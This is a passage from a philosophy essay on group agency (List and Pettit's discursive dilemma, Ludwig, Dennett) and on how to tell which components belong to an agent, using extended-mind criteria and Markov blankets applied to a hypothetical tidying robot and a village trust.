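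The trust could instead give up anonymity. If it always adopts Ruth's judgments, it will be as consistent as she is, but it will also start to resemble the shell company. Another option is to limit universal domain. Suppose the members can stand in a row so that, on every proposition, the supporters are all to one side of the opponents. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so majority voting gives the group her whole set of judgments. The trustees can't line up in this way, because the votes on p and q require Ruth to stand between Owen and Nadia, which leaves the only supporter of "p and q" with an opponent on each side.

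A group could also give up completeness and accept only what a very large majority supports. For k propositions, counting each with its negation as one, requiring support from more than (k − 1)/k of the members guarantees consistency. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so the dissenters on all of them add up to less than the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts everything the group accepts, and she is consistent. With three propositions and three trustees, the rule requires unanimity, and the trust would accept nothing about its bridge. List and Pettit observe that most groups with such a rule would be unable to get anything done.

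*Group Agency* adds a procedure that is closer to how committees often work. The members take a provisional vote, compare the result with what the group has already accepted, and decide what to revise if they conflict. The members must therefore keep track of the group's judgments as well as their own.

### From the gap to an agent

The premise-based trust accepts a judgment that most of its trustees reject. In the philosopher Moen's reconstruction, List and Pettit argue from such cases that the judgment must belong to the group, since few or none of the members hold it. They also argue that we miss something important about the group's control over its judgments unless we treat the group as an agent in its own right. Moen doubts this and regards groups as fictional agents.

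As it stands, the inference is not justified. Suppose three people guess that a jar holds 400, 500 and 720 sweets. The average is 540, which nobody guessed, but it would be strange to conclude that a fourth thinker believes there are 540 sweets. The average differs from all three guesses only because it combines them.

The output of a procedure is a judgment only if it functions as one. Because the trust accepted "p and q", the treasurer goes to the builder, the trust can't spend the same money on a bench, and the trustees would have to explain themselves if they announced next month that the bridge was safe all along. If they had filed the result and forgotten it, the same gap would have existed, but the trust would not have represented anything.

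The gap isn't necessary either. If Ruth, Owen and Nadia agreed on everything, the same treasurer would still follow the same deed and minutes. It would be odd if the trust stopped being an agent whenever its trustees agreed.

The gap does support the weaker claim that talk of the group's judgments is not redundant. List and Pettit contrast their view with "redundant realism", on which group agents exist but we could easily replace any statement about them with one about their members. Trying to predict the premise-based trust's decision by asking each trustee whether the conditions for a repair were met would give the wrong answer. Three trustees can answer two yes-or-no questions in 64 ways. Sixteen of these lead to a repair, and in six of those only one trustee accepts "p and q". Someone who knows that the trust has accepted "p and q" can predict the repair without knowing which of the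 sixteen occurred. This is a small example of Pettit's robustness across inner realisations.

A sceptic can answer that the votes on p and q, together with the rule, predict the decision just as well. List and Pettit can accept this. List says in *Group agency and social ontology* that good social science often has to ascribe attitudes to groups, but also that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. The disagreement is therefore about whether a robust and useful pattern in what the members do can amount to an agent. If functionalism is true, it can, provided that the pattern includes states that work as goals and representations. The case for group agents therefore depends mostly on premises 2 and 3. The discursive dilemma shows why majority voting cannot always give a group coherent attitudes, but a group that solves the dilemma might still fail to be an agent.

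### Ludwig's reply

Kirk Ludwig argues that sentences about what groups do can be true without any agents besides the individuals. He starts from sentences such as "We lifted the piano". Four competitors in a strength contest might say this to mean that each of them lifted it alone, while four removal workers would mean that they lifted it together. In simplified form:

- Separately: for each x among us, there is a lifting e, and x alone brought e about.
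- Together: there is one lifting e, each x among us contributed to e, and nobody else did.

On the second reading there is one event with several agents, and each of those agents is a person.

Johannes Himmelreich objected to this analysis with a version of the discursive dilemma. Three judges vote on whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant breached it and whether the court followed due process. Each judge thinks a different condition fails, so none finds the defendant guilty. But each condition gets two of the three votes, so the court finds the defendant guilty. In *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, Ludwig (2017) replies that "finds guilty" has two meanings here. When a judge finds someone guilty, she forms an opinion on the evidence. When the court finds someone guilty, the judges together produce an official result that none of them could produce alone.

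Himmelreich also argued that nobody can convict by accident, so if no judge intends the conviction, the court must be a further agent that intends it. In Ludwig's view, the judges do intend it. Each intends in advance that they will convict if every condition gets a majority and acquit if not. Once every condition has a majority, each therefore intends that they convict, while still thinking the evidence is insufficient. Owen could be in the same position. He believes the trust can't afford the repair, but he accepted the deed and intends that the trustees do what it requires.

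This is convincing for willing participants, but less so if Owen has stopped caring about the trust, attends only because resigning would be awkward, and hopes that the builder never turns up. His vote still helps to produce the decision, but it is doubtful that he intends the repair in any sense. Large firms raise the same doubt, since many employees know nothing of the decisions they help to carry out. Ludwig's *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) treats positions in a company as status roles. These roles exist because people collectively accept them, and their occupants fulfil them partly through their own intentional actions. The account therefore requires fewer intentions about each decision, but more general acceptance of the roles.

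Raimo Tuomela, by contrast, held that people can think and act in the "we-mode", for a group's reasons and under a collective commitment, and that this does not reduce to thinking and acting in the "I-mode", as private individuals. Tuomela's *Response to Kirk Ludwig’s paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning* reports Ludwig's reply that individualism can still be true even if the we-mode is irreducible, because it might be a way of thinking that only individuals engage in.

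In *The Ontology of Collective Action*, Ludwig asks only whether sentences about group action need group agents in order to be true, and sets aside whether some groups are in fact agents. Successfully paraphrasing "the trust repaired the bridge" without referring to a group agent would therefore remove one reason to believe that some groups are agents, but it would not refute List and Pettit's argument that they are.

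Ludwig makes a concession that List and Pettit could use. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, the citizens of China carry out the functional organisation of a human mind and are connected to a human body. The body butters some toast, while the citizens only do things like push buttons. Ludwig says that if functionalism is true, this system is an individual agent, and it does not matter that its components are agents too. He concludes that the case has no bearing on sentences about groups. But if the right organisation can make one agent out of a billion people, it should be able to make one out of a village trust, provided the trust's organisation is rich enough. By Pettit's standard, which a tidying robot meets, it probably is. Ludwig grants functionalism only for the sake of argument, so he can still reject premise 2. He would then need an argument about the nature of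 minds, which an analysis of plural sentences does not provide.

### Predicting what a group will do

Daniel Dennett puts much less weight on what is inside a system. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as rational. For instance, the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to suppose that it wants to win and can see that its queen is in danger. Philosophers call this view interpretationism, and some have applied it to language models.

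Deborah Tollefsen has argued along these lines that organisations really have beliefs and aims. Suppose a supplier hears that a supermarket chain wants to expand into Scotland and that the chain believes a rival will get there by spring. The supplier can predict that the chain will soon be signing leases, even if it knows none of the managers. Tollefsen also points out that people assess organisations for coherence, as they do individuals, which brings her close to Carol Rovane's view that rational unity makes something one agent. Her argument doesn't require a group's beliefs and aims to differ from its members', so it works equally well for a board that always agrees.

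The main objection is that a system can be easy to interpret without having any goals or representations of its own. A remote-controlled marionette behaves as if it wanted things, and so does a sufficiently large look-up table. Dennett can fairly reply that once we know about the marionette's operator, we predict better by interpreting her, because the puppet's behaviour changes whenever she changes her mind. The same goes for the shell company and its owner. He can also say that a look-up table large enough to pass for a person could never exist. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why such a table wouldn't be an agent if it did exist. Pettit's requirement on inner organisation does explain this.

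Dennett's answer about the marionette also helps reductionists. If we decide what counts as an agent by what gives the best predictions, someone who knew enough about Ruth, Owen and Nadia might never need to treat the trust as one. Dennett would reply that this person would be missing a real pattern, like someone who calculated a chess program's moves transistor by transistor and never noticed that it was defending its queen. This reply is good when the pattern supports many predictions. It is weaker for a market, because saying that "the market expects a rate cut" lets us predict little beyond a few prices.

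### Taking a group at its word

Pettit has come to think that only interpersonal engagement with a group, not observation from outside, can justify calling it an agent. An observer has good reason to explain the tidying robot's movements by goals and representations. But the members of a group are themselves agents, so their own aims could always account for what they do.

Suppose the trust announces through its secretary that the bridge will reopen in June. If no builder has come by May, a villager who relies on the announcement can point this out, and the trust can either admit the failure and act or explain why it has changed its mind. Others can hold the trust to its statements without supposing that it feels embarrassed, but only if those statements are consistent enough. This is one reason the discursive dilemma matters so much to Pettit.

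The rival explanation still applies when people talk to the group, though. When a trustee answers the villager's complaint, Ludwig could say that the three trustees made a promise together and are now answering for it together. Pettit might reply that the promise also binds later trustees, who never made it. But Ludwig's status roles can explain this too, since a new trustee may accept the duties that already come with her seat. Requiring engagement also seems too narrow. Nobody can talk with a honeybee swarm, yet experiments with nest boxes provide evidence about its goals that is at least as good as a company's press releases. Pettit could limit his claim to groups of people, whose personal aims offer a rival explanation that a bee's do not. His claim would then be about our evidence for group agents, and the functional definition would still determine what they are.

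Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how a group agent could begin. According to Pettit, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason at the collective level. But undertaking something is what agents do, so it is hard to see how the collective could do this without already being an agent.

The village trust suggests an answer to Townsend's question. Before the trust existed, Ruth, Owen and Nadia agreed on a deed. That was a joint action of the kind Bratman describes, and the agents were three people. The trust first acted later, when the treasurer paid a bill on the basis of the minutes. This answer depends on Bratman being right that people can act together on shared intentions without forming a further agent. If agreeing on a deed already required a plural subject with its own intentions, Townsend's question would arise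 again about how that subject began.

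## What makes a component part of an agent

Pettit's treatment of the marionette still needs a rule for what counts as part of the system. Most candidate rules come from a debate among philosophers about whether a notebook or a phone can be part of someone's mind. Being part of a mind is not quite the same as being part of an agent, since a person's hand is part of her although it does no thinking. But the rules are still worth testing on the tidying system's camera, program, arm, power supply and contractor.

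### Coupling

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, start from cases in which a person and an outside object act on each other. They call the pair a coupled system. As a test of parthood, the idea is that a component is part of an agent if:

- it and the rest of the agent affect each other;
- it helps to govern what they do together, here and now;
- removing it would make them worse at what they do.

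Tomczyk's claim that a person and a device can form one agent relies on a condition of this kind.

Almost everything in and around the tidying system passes the test. The system can't pick up a cup without the camera, the program and the arm, and the camera's images change when the arm moves something. The contractor passes too, because he empties the bin that the arm fills, and it would overflow without him. Even the power grid largely passes. The arm draws extra current whenever it lifts a cup, a power station supplies that current, and a drop in voltage would slow the arm down. Only the passer-by who drops litter clearly fails, since the system does no worse without him.

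Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, mock the idea of the extended mind by imagining someone who asks why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and is told that it was coupled to a mathematician. They charge that arguments for the extended mind commit a "coupling-constitution fallacy". The fallacy is to show that an object and an agent affect each other (coupling) and then conclude that the object is part of the agent (constitution). The nerve cells leading to a muscle make it contract, for example, but they are not part of the muscle.

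The muscle example shows only that x can be coupled to y without being part of y. But Clark and Chalmers claim that x and y together make up some larger thing z, and the nerve and the muscle are both parts of a body. Lassiter and Kagan (2013), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy*, state the disputed inference in these terms and argue that the charge of fallacy fails. Still, coupling alone can't be enough, because a planet and its moon constantly pull on each other without pursuing anything together.

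Clark thinks the pencil joke doesn't address his claim, which is only that a pencil can belong to a system that thinks. In a reply quoted in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), he finds it "almost unintelligible" to ask whether a single part is cognitive, whether that part is a neuron or a pencil. This is a good answer to the joke, because the camera on the ceiling doesn't tidy anything by itself either but may still be part of the system that tidies.

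Adams and Aizawa also make a demand that is harder to meet. They want a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and they admit that psychology has no settled one. They propose that cognition must involve non-derived content, meaning representations that don't get their meaning from a convention. A white flag means surrender because people have agreed that it does, but a thought about a dog is about a dog without any such agreement. They argue from evidence, rather than by definition, that cognitive processes of this kind take place in brains and do not extend into tools. DVD players and digital cameras also process information, but differently from brains and from each other.

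This would be a poor test of whether a component is part of an agent. A hand and the tidying arm are both parts of agents, but neither has content of any kind. If the program's map gets its meaning from the programmer, nothing in the tidying system is cognitive by this test, although the system is still an agent by Pettit's standard.

Gentry accepts that coupling needs a supporting theory, but offers a theory of control instead of cognition. Suppose a driver on a long, empty road switches on cruise control. The device processes information about the car's speed and keeps it steady without her help, she expects it to do so, and she has delegated the job to it. Gentry argues that under these conditions the driver and device form one extended control system. The conditions are minimum benchmarks, not a full definition.

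These conditions exclude the power grid, which processes no information about the floor, but they also include the owner. When she switches on the tidying system and goes home, she has delegated a task to it and expects results, so she and the system would form one extended control system. If we applied the same conditions to people, the contractor would also meet them, because he checks how full the bin is and the owner expects him to empty it, having given him the job. We can therefore use delegation to identify who arranged for the work to get done, but not to clearly separate an agent's parts from its helpers.

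### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers propose a more selective test, the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world belongs to the thinking if it does something we would readily count as thinking had it happened inside the head.

Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the imagination but only about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players rotate shapes partly to find out whether they will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a brain implant did the same job at the same speed, we would count it as part of the player's thinking, and they see no reason to treat the screen differently. Adams and Aizawa answer that the shapes on the screen are the blocks the player has to rotate, not representations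 of them.

The better-known example is about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook. A twin identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but with 51st Street written in his notebook, would walk to 51st Street. They conclude that Otto himself, as an agent, is spread over his body and his notebook.

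They point to four features that make the notebook part of his mind:

- **Constancy.** Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- **Access.** He can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Trust.** He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

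Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief needs the last of these.

The tidying system has no head, but we can imagine packing all its equipment into one casing on wheels. The camera would then be its eye and the program its brain, so by the parity principle both count as parts of the agent. The camera also meets the criteria of constancy, access and trust. The program uses its images before every action, and the arm treats a photograph of a cup as a real cup only because the program accepts those images without checking them. The criterion of past conscious endorsement doesn't apply to a system that may not be conscious.

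The power grid is not part of the machine's mind. It supplies energy without taking part in the reasoning, just as blood brings sugar to the brain, and the same would be true of a battery inside the casing. The contractor is also excluded, because emptying a bin isn't thinking. The arm's usual work isn't thinking either, although the arm would still be part of the machine's body. But if the arm tapped an object to find out whether it was a cup or a photograph, the tap would count as part of the machine's thinking, like rotating a shape in Tetris to see whether it fits.

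Many philosophers worry that minds would then spread much too far. Adams and Aizawa object that a rock would count as part of your memory if you always carried it, used it often and trusted it. That seems unfair, because it is hard to see what information you would retrieve from a rock. The worry is more serious for things that do provide information, such as the internet. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought that the internet would fail several of the criteria for most people. Today, someone who looks up every address on her phone and never doubts the answer meets the criteria of constancy, access and trust about as fully as Otto does.

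Only the requirement of past endorsement prevents the woman with the phone from counting as having millions of beliefs about streets she has never heard of. If Clark and Chalmers keep that requirement, they exclude beliefs that people pick up without noticing, but if they drop it, she already believes the whole directory. They reply that belief fades out gradually as the features weaken, and that in some intermediate cases there may be no answer. But hers isn't an intermediate case, since constancy, access and trust are all strong. It would be more convincing to say that Otto's past endorsement matters because it connects the notebook entry to what he has learned and done, and to accept that people form a few ordinary beliefs without such endorsement.

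Clark and Chalmers also allow that one person's mind may include part of another's. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife Nell to remember them for him at 36 consecutive college championships. The contractor could come to play a similar role. If he phoned every evening to report which areas he had found wet, and the program marked them on its map without checking, his reports would work much as the camera's images do, though he would still have aims of his own.

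### A persistent set of mechanisms

The parity principle applies to one task at a time. Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, thinks we should look at everything a subject does. Psychologists have found stable patterns by testing people with varying materials, for instance on how they process stories, and he argues that the best explanation is that each person has an integrated cognitive system inside the skin. A theory that treats Scrabble tiles as part of a player's mind still needs this internal system and an account of how it deals with the tiles. Calling the system and the tiles together a further cognitive system explains nothing extra, unless the whole is integrated in the same way as the internal system.

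Rupert's test of integration looks for mechanisms that keep contributing together, in overlapping combinations, to many kinds of intelligent behaviour. It goes as follows:

1. List the mechanisms that have made a distinctive causal contribution to any intelligent behaviour of the subject.
2. Take every set M of two or more of these mechanisms, every way of choosing some but not all of its members as a subset A, and every form of behaviour b. For each combination, work out the probability

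   P(A contributes to b, given that the rest of M contributes to b).

3. Rank all these probabilities and find the natural gap between the high ones and the low ones.
4. Count how often each mechanism appears in the sets above the gap, and rank the mechanisms by this count.
5. Find the gap in this second ranking. The cognitive system consists of all the mechanisms above it, and nothing else.

Rupert calculates that four mechanisms give 50 probabilities for a single form of behaviour. In general, n mechanisms give 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1, so the tidying system's five components would give 180. The important count is the one across behaviours. A tool with one use may appear in many high-probability sets for that use but in none for anything else, so it tends to fall below the second gap. Rupert allows that a phone might fall above that gap, because people use phones for many purposes alongside many different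 mechanisms.

The test doesn't apply to the tidying system as it stands, because the system only tidies, and Rupert says that "all bets are off" unless the subject shows a reasonably wide range of intelligent behaviour. Suppose the owner also has it water the plants, fetch lost keys and watch for intruders at night. The camera and the program contribute to all four tasks, so they clearly count as parts. The arm does nothing during the night watch but contributes to the other three tasks, so it probably counts too. The contractor contributes only to tidying, so he doesn't count.

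The power grid contributes to every task, so whatever else is contributing, the probability that the grid is contributing too is 1. By this measure, it is at least as well integrated as the camera. Only the word "distinctive" in step 1 can exclude it. That seems a fair use of the word, because the same current also runs the lights and the kettle. But someone then has to decide what counts as a background condition before doing the calculation, even though the calculation was meant to determine whether components such as the grid are part of the agent.

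Clark objected that the test would break up a mind whose parts work in isolation from one another, as some theories of the brain suppose. Rupert replied that mechanisms can contribute to the same behaviour without interacting, just as two strangers can give to the same charity. Felipe de Brigard objected that a record of past contributions may include mechanisms that are no longer used. As people age, the brain shifts some of the work on certain tasks from areas at the back towards areas at the front.

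In a simplified case with twelve partners, Rupert calculates that a disused mechanism's appearances above the gap drop from 24 to 12, because its old partners now contribute without it. He also amends the test to cover what each mechanism would contribute in realistic situations, not just what it has contributed so far. This seems right, because an old arm that its owner has thrown away is no longer part of the system, even if it lifted many cups last year.

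### Changing the part and changing the whole

Biologists have a similar problem when they explain how an animal does something. A mouse's stomach goes on digesting while the mouse swims through a maze, but it isn't one of the working parts of the mouse's navigation. The philosopher of science Carl Craver proposed a test for working parts, called mutual manipulability. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, sets it out and tries to repair it. Let ψ be what the whole system S does, and φ what a component X does. X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if and only if:

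1. X's φ-ing is part of S's ψ-ing; and
2. some ideal intervention on X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing, and some ideal intervention on S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

An intervention on one thing is ideal if it affects a second thing only through its effect on the first. For a mouse in a maze, interfering with its hippocampus, a brain region that maps space, should change how the mouse navigates, and giving the mouse a different route to find should change what its hippocampus does.

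David Kaplan applied the test to the extended mind, hoping to avoid the dispute about what makes a process cognitive. He discusses an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks and kept glancing back at the original instead of memorising it. When they had to fix their gaze on one spot, the task took them much longer, and giving them the task changed how their eyes moved. So the eye movements count as a working part of the performance. Gravity doesn't count, because copying blocks has no effect on it, even though changing gravity might change how people copy blocks.

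The camera, program and arm easily meet condition 2. If someone covers the camera's lens, the tidying stops, and when the system tidies a different room, the camera produces different images. Unlike gravity, the power grid also responds to what the system does. Cutting the power stops the tidying, and more vigorous tidying draws more current. The contractor responds too. If he leaves the bin full, the arm has nowhere to put the next cup, and after an untidy day he has more to carry downstairs. Condition 2 therefore admits everything that coupling did, so condition 1 has to exclude whatever is not part of the agent.

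Kaplan leaves condition 1 out, and Krickel shows why he needs it. Tiredness makes people sleep and sleep makes them less tired, so each can be used to change the other, but neither is part of the other. Without condition 1, the test would wrongly count them as parts, which is the confusion of causing with constituting that Adams and Aizawa complained about. Krickel takes the condition to mean that the component's activity happens within the space and time that the whole activity occupies.

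Michael Baumgartner and Wendy Wilutzky object that this assumes an answer to where the activity ends. Krickel replies that it assumes very little, since the mouse's digestion also takes place where the mouse is swimming and is still not a working part of its navigation. This reply is reasonable for an animal with a skin, but it is less helpful for the tidying system, whose program may run on a server hundreds of miles from the floor. If the tidying takes place partly at the server, we need a reason to deny that it also takes place at the power station. The contractor's case depends on time as well as space. He comes after the day's last cup is in the bin, so he is inside the activity only if we count a full day's tidying as one process.

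Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter found a different fault, which affects the test even for mice. Suppose an engineer wants to change the tidying as a whole, perhaps by speeding it up or moving it to another room, to see what happens to the arm. The tidying consists of what the components do, so she has to change what at least one of them does. Her intervention therefore changes the whole and at least one part of it by separate routes. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed". If every intervention on a whole is fat-handed, none is ideal, and nothing can meet condition 2.

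One repair uses the philosopher James Woodward's looser definition of an ideal intervention. Under this definition, an intervention may change two things directly if one depends on the other non-causally, as a whole depends on its parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter then use timing to separate causes from parts, since an effect comes after its cause, while a whole changes at the same moment as its parts.

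But two unrelated things can also change at the same moment, as when a switch turns on a lamp and a fan. To rule this out, the engineer would have to show that no intervention could change the tidying without also changing some component, and she can't try every intervention. She can only argue that constitution is the best explanation of her results so far. Krickel adds that this version of the test identifies sets of parts but doesn't explain what makes any one component a part.

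Krickel's own repair divides the whole activity into phases. A component's activity is relevant if it lies within the whole activity, one phase of the whole causes it, and it causes another phase. For example, the arm drives towards a cup because, in an earlier phase, the camera filmed the cup and the program selected it. The arm's movement then causes a later phase, in which the cup drops into the bin. The engineer can check the first link by moving the cup and the second by blocking the wheels. Both are ordinary causal experiments, so the repair avoids the problem of fat-handedness. The problem of the power station remains, because turning on the arm's motor causes the station to deliver more current, which then helps to lift the cup.

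Krickel thinks the main remaining difficulty is that the test counts too much as part of the mind. It treats the arm movements of people copying blocks as part of a cognitive performance, and by the same reasoning Otto's legs are part of his finding the museum. Krickel therefore also requires the cognitive parts of a performance to be "behaviour unspecific", which roughly means not tied to one particular behaviour. This extra condition isn't needed to decide what belongs to an agent. Otto's legs are part of Otto, and the arm is a natural part of a tidying system, so including them is an advantage of the test.

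### Networks that sustain themselves

Mutual manipulability can identify the working parts of an activity only once we have picked out the activity. Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson's criterion, operational closure, is meant to identify the whole system as well as its parts. It belongs to the same tradition as Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, which requires an agent to draw its own boundary.

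A network of processes is operationally closed if its processes produce and sustain one another. In a plant, for example, the leaves make sugar, the roots grow on that sugar and take up water, and the stem carries the water to the leaves, which need it to make more sugar. A process belongs to the network if it helps to sustain the network and the network helps to sustain it. Sunlight helps to sustain the plant, but the plant does nothing to keep the sun shining, so sunlight is an enabling condition outside the network. The plant also produces the shade beneath it, but if that shade does nothing for the plant, it is only a by-product.

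Di Paolo and Thompson also require the processes to be precarious, meaning that each would stop or run down without support from the others. This requirement excludes crystals, which chemical interactions build into distinct things but which then last without any further activity. A plant's roots, by contrast, die if its leaves stop making sugar.

In 2022 Jimmy Lewis-Martin applied this criterion to groups. He treats precariousness as less important than closure because he thinks the other requirements for agency would exclude crystals anyway. In his view, some corporations depend on the laws that protect private property as a plant depends on sunlight, while minimum-wage laws constrain corporations without being part of them. Employees are part of a firm because their work keeps it going and it keeps their work going. They needn't know or share its aims. Nor do they need to be human, since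 software that places advertisements can be as much a part of a firm as the person who used to do the job.

Lewis-Martin illustrates closure with two people painting a house. If one gets injured, the other can carry on, so the pair is not a closed network. By this standard, neither were Ruth and Owen when they painted the fence. But if one person finds the customers and the other paints, and neither gets paid without the other's work, the pair may have become a closed network. Lewis-Martin also accepts a group that List and Pettit reject, a human chain that bystanders form to throw a lifebelt to a struggling swimmer. If someone in the middle lets go, the chain breaks. The same reasoning seems to cover two neighbours while they carry a sofa. He could still deny that the neighbours are an agent, since closure is a condition for being an individual and agency requires more.

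Customers are a problem for Lewis-Martin's account. He says that a business needs them, as an organism needs food and water, but that they aren't part of it. Yet the money people spend at a bakery keeps the bakers baking, and the baking keeps people buying there. A customer could buy her bread somewhere else, but a baker could also work somewhere else. If we count baking at this bakery as a process, it stops when the bakery closes, and so does buying from this bakery, so both seem to be inside the loop. The problem is harder because Lewis-Martin describes a university as a network in which staff and students depend on one another, and students pay for teaching much as customers pay for bread.

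He could answer that a firm creates the positions its employees fill. The bakery created the job of night baker and will look for someone else if she leaves, but it did not create anybody's wish for bread. This would also explain why students are different, because a university sets up courses and admits people to places on them. The answer is plausible, but it adds something to closure, because it separates the baker from the customer by whether the firm created the role, rather than by whether it sustains the process.

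The tidying system on its own fails this test completely. Its feedback loop carries information, but its components don't maintain one another, so there is no closed network for any of them to belong to. If the arm breaks, the camera and the program keep running, and if a lens cracks, nothing in the system can repair it.

A network does appear if we consider more than the machine. Suppose a small cleaning firm owns the system. Clean floors bring in fees, which pay for the contractor, server space, and repairs to the camera and arm. Each of these then helps to produce the next clean floor. Under closure, the firm therefore has a boundary, although the machine alone does not. The camera, program and arm are inside that boundary. The contractor is too, at least if he works mainly for this firm, since his round would end without it. The power grid is outside because it would run just as well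 if the firm closed.

### The verdicts compared

| Component | Coupling | Parity and trust | Rupert's test, with several tasks | Mutual manipulability | Closure, machine alone | Closure, cleaning firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | In | In | In | In | No network | In |
| Program | In | In | In | In | No network | In |
| Arm | In | Out, unless it moves things to learn about them | Probably in | In | No network | In |
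| Power grid | Probably in | Out | Out, if its contribution is not distinctive | In, if the tidying extends to the power station | No network | Out |
| Contractor | In | Out | Out | In, if a day's tidying is one process | No network | In |

The criteria agree on the camera and the program whenever they find a system. Their disagreement about the arm is mostly superficial, because parity tests for parts of a mind, and an agent can have parts that do no thinking. The power grid is harder to classify, since it affects everything the system does and the system slightly affects it. The criteria that exclude it all require more than cause and effect. Parity requires a part to do some of the thinking, Rupert requires it to make a distinctive contribution, and closure requires it to depend on the system in return.

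The criteria disagree most about the contractor, but not because he is a person. If a chute replaced him and the firm paid for its upkeep, every entry in his row would stay the same. So under these criteria, whether something is a part doesn't depend on whether it is itself an agent.

Much of the disagreement comes from starting with different wholes, such as a mind, a day's tidying or a firm that has to pay its bills. Mathematical tests try to avoid choosing a whole in advance by looking for a boundary in the statistics of how the components change. Pettit's definition suggests another way to choose, which is to count as parts of an agent the components through which its goals and representations guide what it does. The arm is then a part because the program's map directs it, but the contractor isn't, because he comes every evening whatever the map shows. If the program sent for him whenever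 the bin was full, its representations would guide him too, and he would look more like a part. But a taxi driver doesn't become part of everyone who phones for a taxi, so this criterion needs refining.

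## Mathematical tests for where an agent ends

Mathematical tests for an agent's boundary use records of how components change, or experiments on them. One test is to find variables that screen off the rest, and another is to measure how well a system's past predicts its future. A third is to determine what would adapt if its actions had different effects, and a fourth is to find information that components carry only together.

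### Markov blankets

Let μ be the internal states of a system, η the external states and b a set of states between them. The set b is a Markov blanket if

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

Once we know the blanket states, the internal states give us no further information about the external ones, and vice versa. Strictly, the blanket is the smallest set of states that separates the two in this way. Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 as a tool for statistical inference (*Markov Blankets in the Brain*, 2020). *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives two examples: sensory receptors and muscles separate a brain from the objects around it, and a membrane with its actin filaments separates the inside of a bacillus from the outside.

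In a network of causes without loops, a simple rule finds the blanket of a variable. It consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. One pass of the tidying system is such a network, with five variables in a chain:

cup → image → map → command → movement

Each arrow means that one variable affects the next. With initials for the first four variables and v for the movement, the joint probability is

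p(c, i, m, k, v) = p(c) p(i | c) p(m | i) p(k | m) p(v | k)

where k is the command. Dividing by p(m) turns the first three factors into p(c, i | m), and the last two are p(k, v | m). So the map is a blanket between the cup and image on one side and the command and movement on the other. But the equation is symmetrical, so it does not tell us which side is the agent.

The map is also only one of many blankets. Since no variable in the chain has two causes, the blanket of any set is simply its immediate neighbours:

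| Inside | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Image, command | Cup, movement |
| Image, map | Cup, command | Movement |
| Cup | Image | Map, command, movement |
| Cup, movement | Image, command | Map |

Of the 30 ways to choose some but not all of the five variables, 14 leave something outside the blanket. The choice in the top row is a sensible boundary for the program. The choice in the bottom row makes the cup and the arm's movement the system and the program's map its environment. Both satisfy the definition equally well.

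Markov blankets became important in this debate through Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory of how things that persist stay within a small range of possible states. Its supporters use a blanket to mark a thing's boundary. They divide the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry influence outwards. *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* claims that every living system has a Markov blanket.

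Bruineberg, Dolega, Dewhurst and Baltieri object to this use in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a scientist's model and help with inference, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and its surroundings. Finding a Pearl blanket does not establish that there is a Friston blanket. Similarly, an isobar on a weather map helps forecasters but does not mark a physical barrier in the air.

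*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two kinds of blanket are the same construct in two mathematical settings, static inference and systems that change randomly over time. It adds that the free energy principle can be read as a modelling tool, without claiming that blankets exist in the world. This second reply defends the mathematics but not the blanket as a real boundary, since Bruineberg and colleagues had already granted that a blanket can be a useful line in a model.

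It is also doubtful that blankets appear everywhere people have assumed. The rule about causes and effects holds for networks without loops, and *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions whether having few direct connections is enough to produce a blanket in other systems. Suppose somebody turns off the lights while the tidying system is running. The camera's image goes black and the arm stops, but the map still shows a cup by the door, and the cup is still there. The present states of the camera and arm therefore do not screen off the program from the floor, because the map and the floor both retain the cup's position from a minute ago. The equation can fail in this way for any system with a memory.

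*On Bayesian mechanics* answers such doubts by arguing that essentially all physical systems have blankets, if we define blankets appropriately. It cites results showing that, for a broad class of random systems, the probability of finding at least an approximate blanket approaches one as the system gets larger. If that is right, blankets are not rare, but they are even less useful for identifying where an agent ends, because nearly everything has one and having one doesn't distinguish a bacterium from a puddle.

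### How well the past predicts the future

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) want a method that visitors to another planet could use to find individuals without knowing what life there looks like. They propose that an individual is a collection of things that carries information from its past into its future. The method needs repeated measurements, a time step, and a division of the variables into a system S and an environment E.

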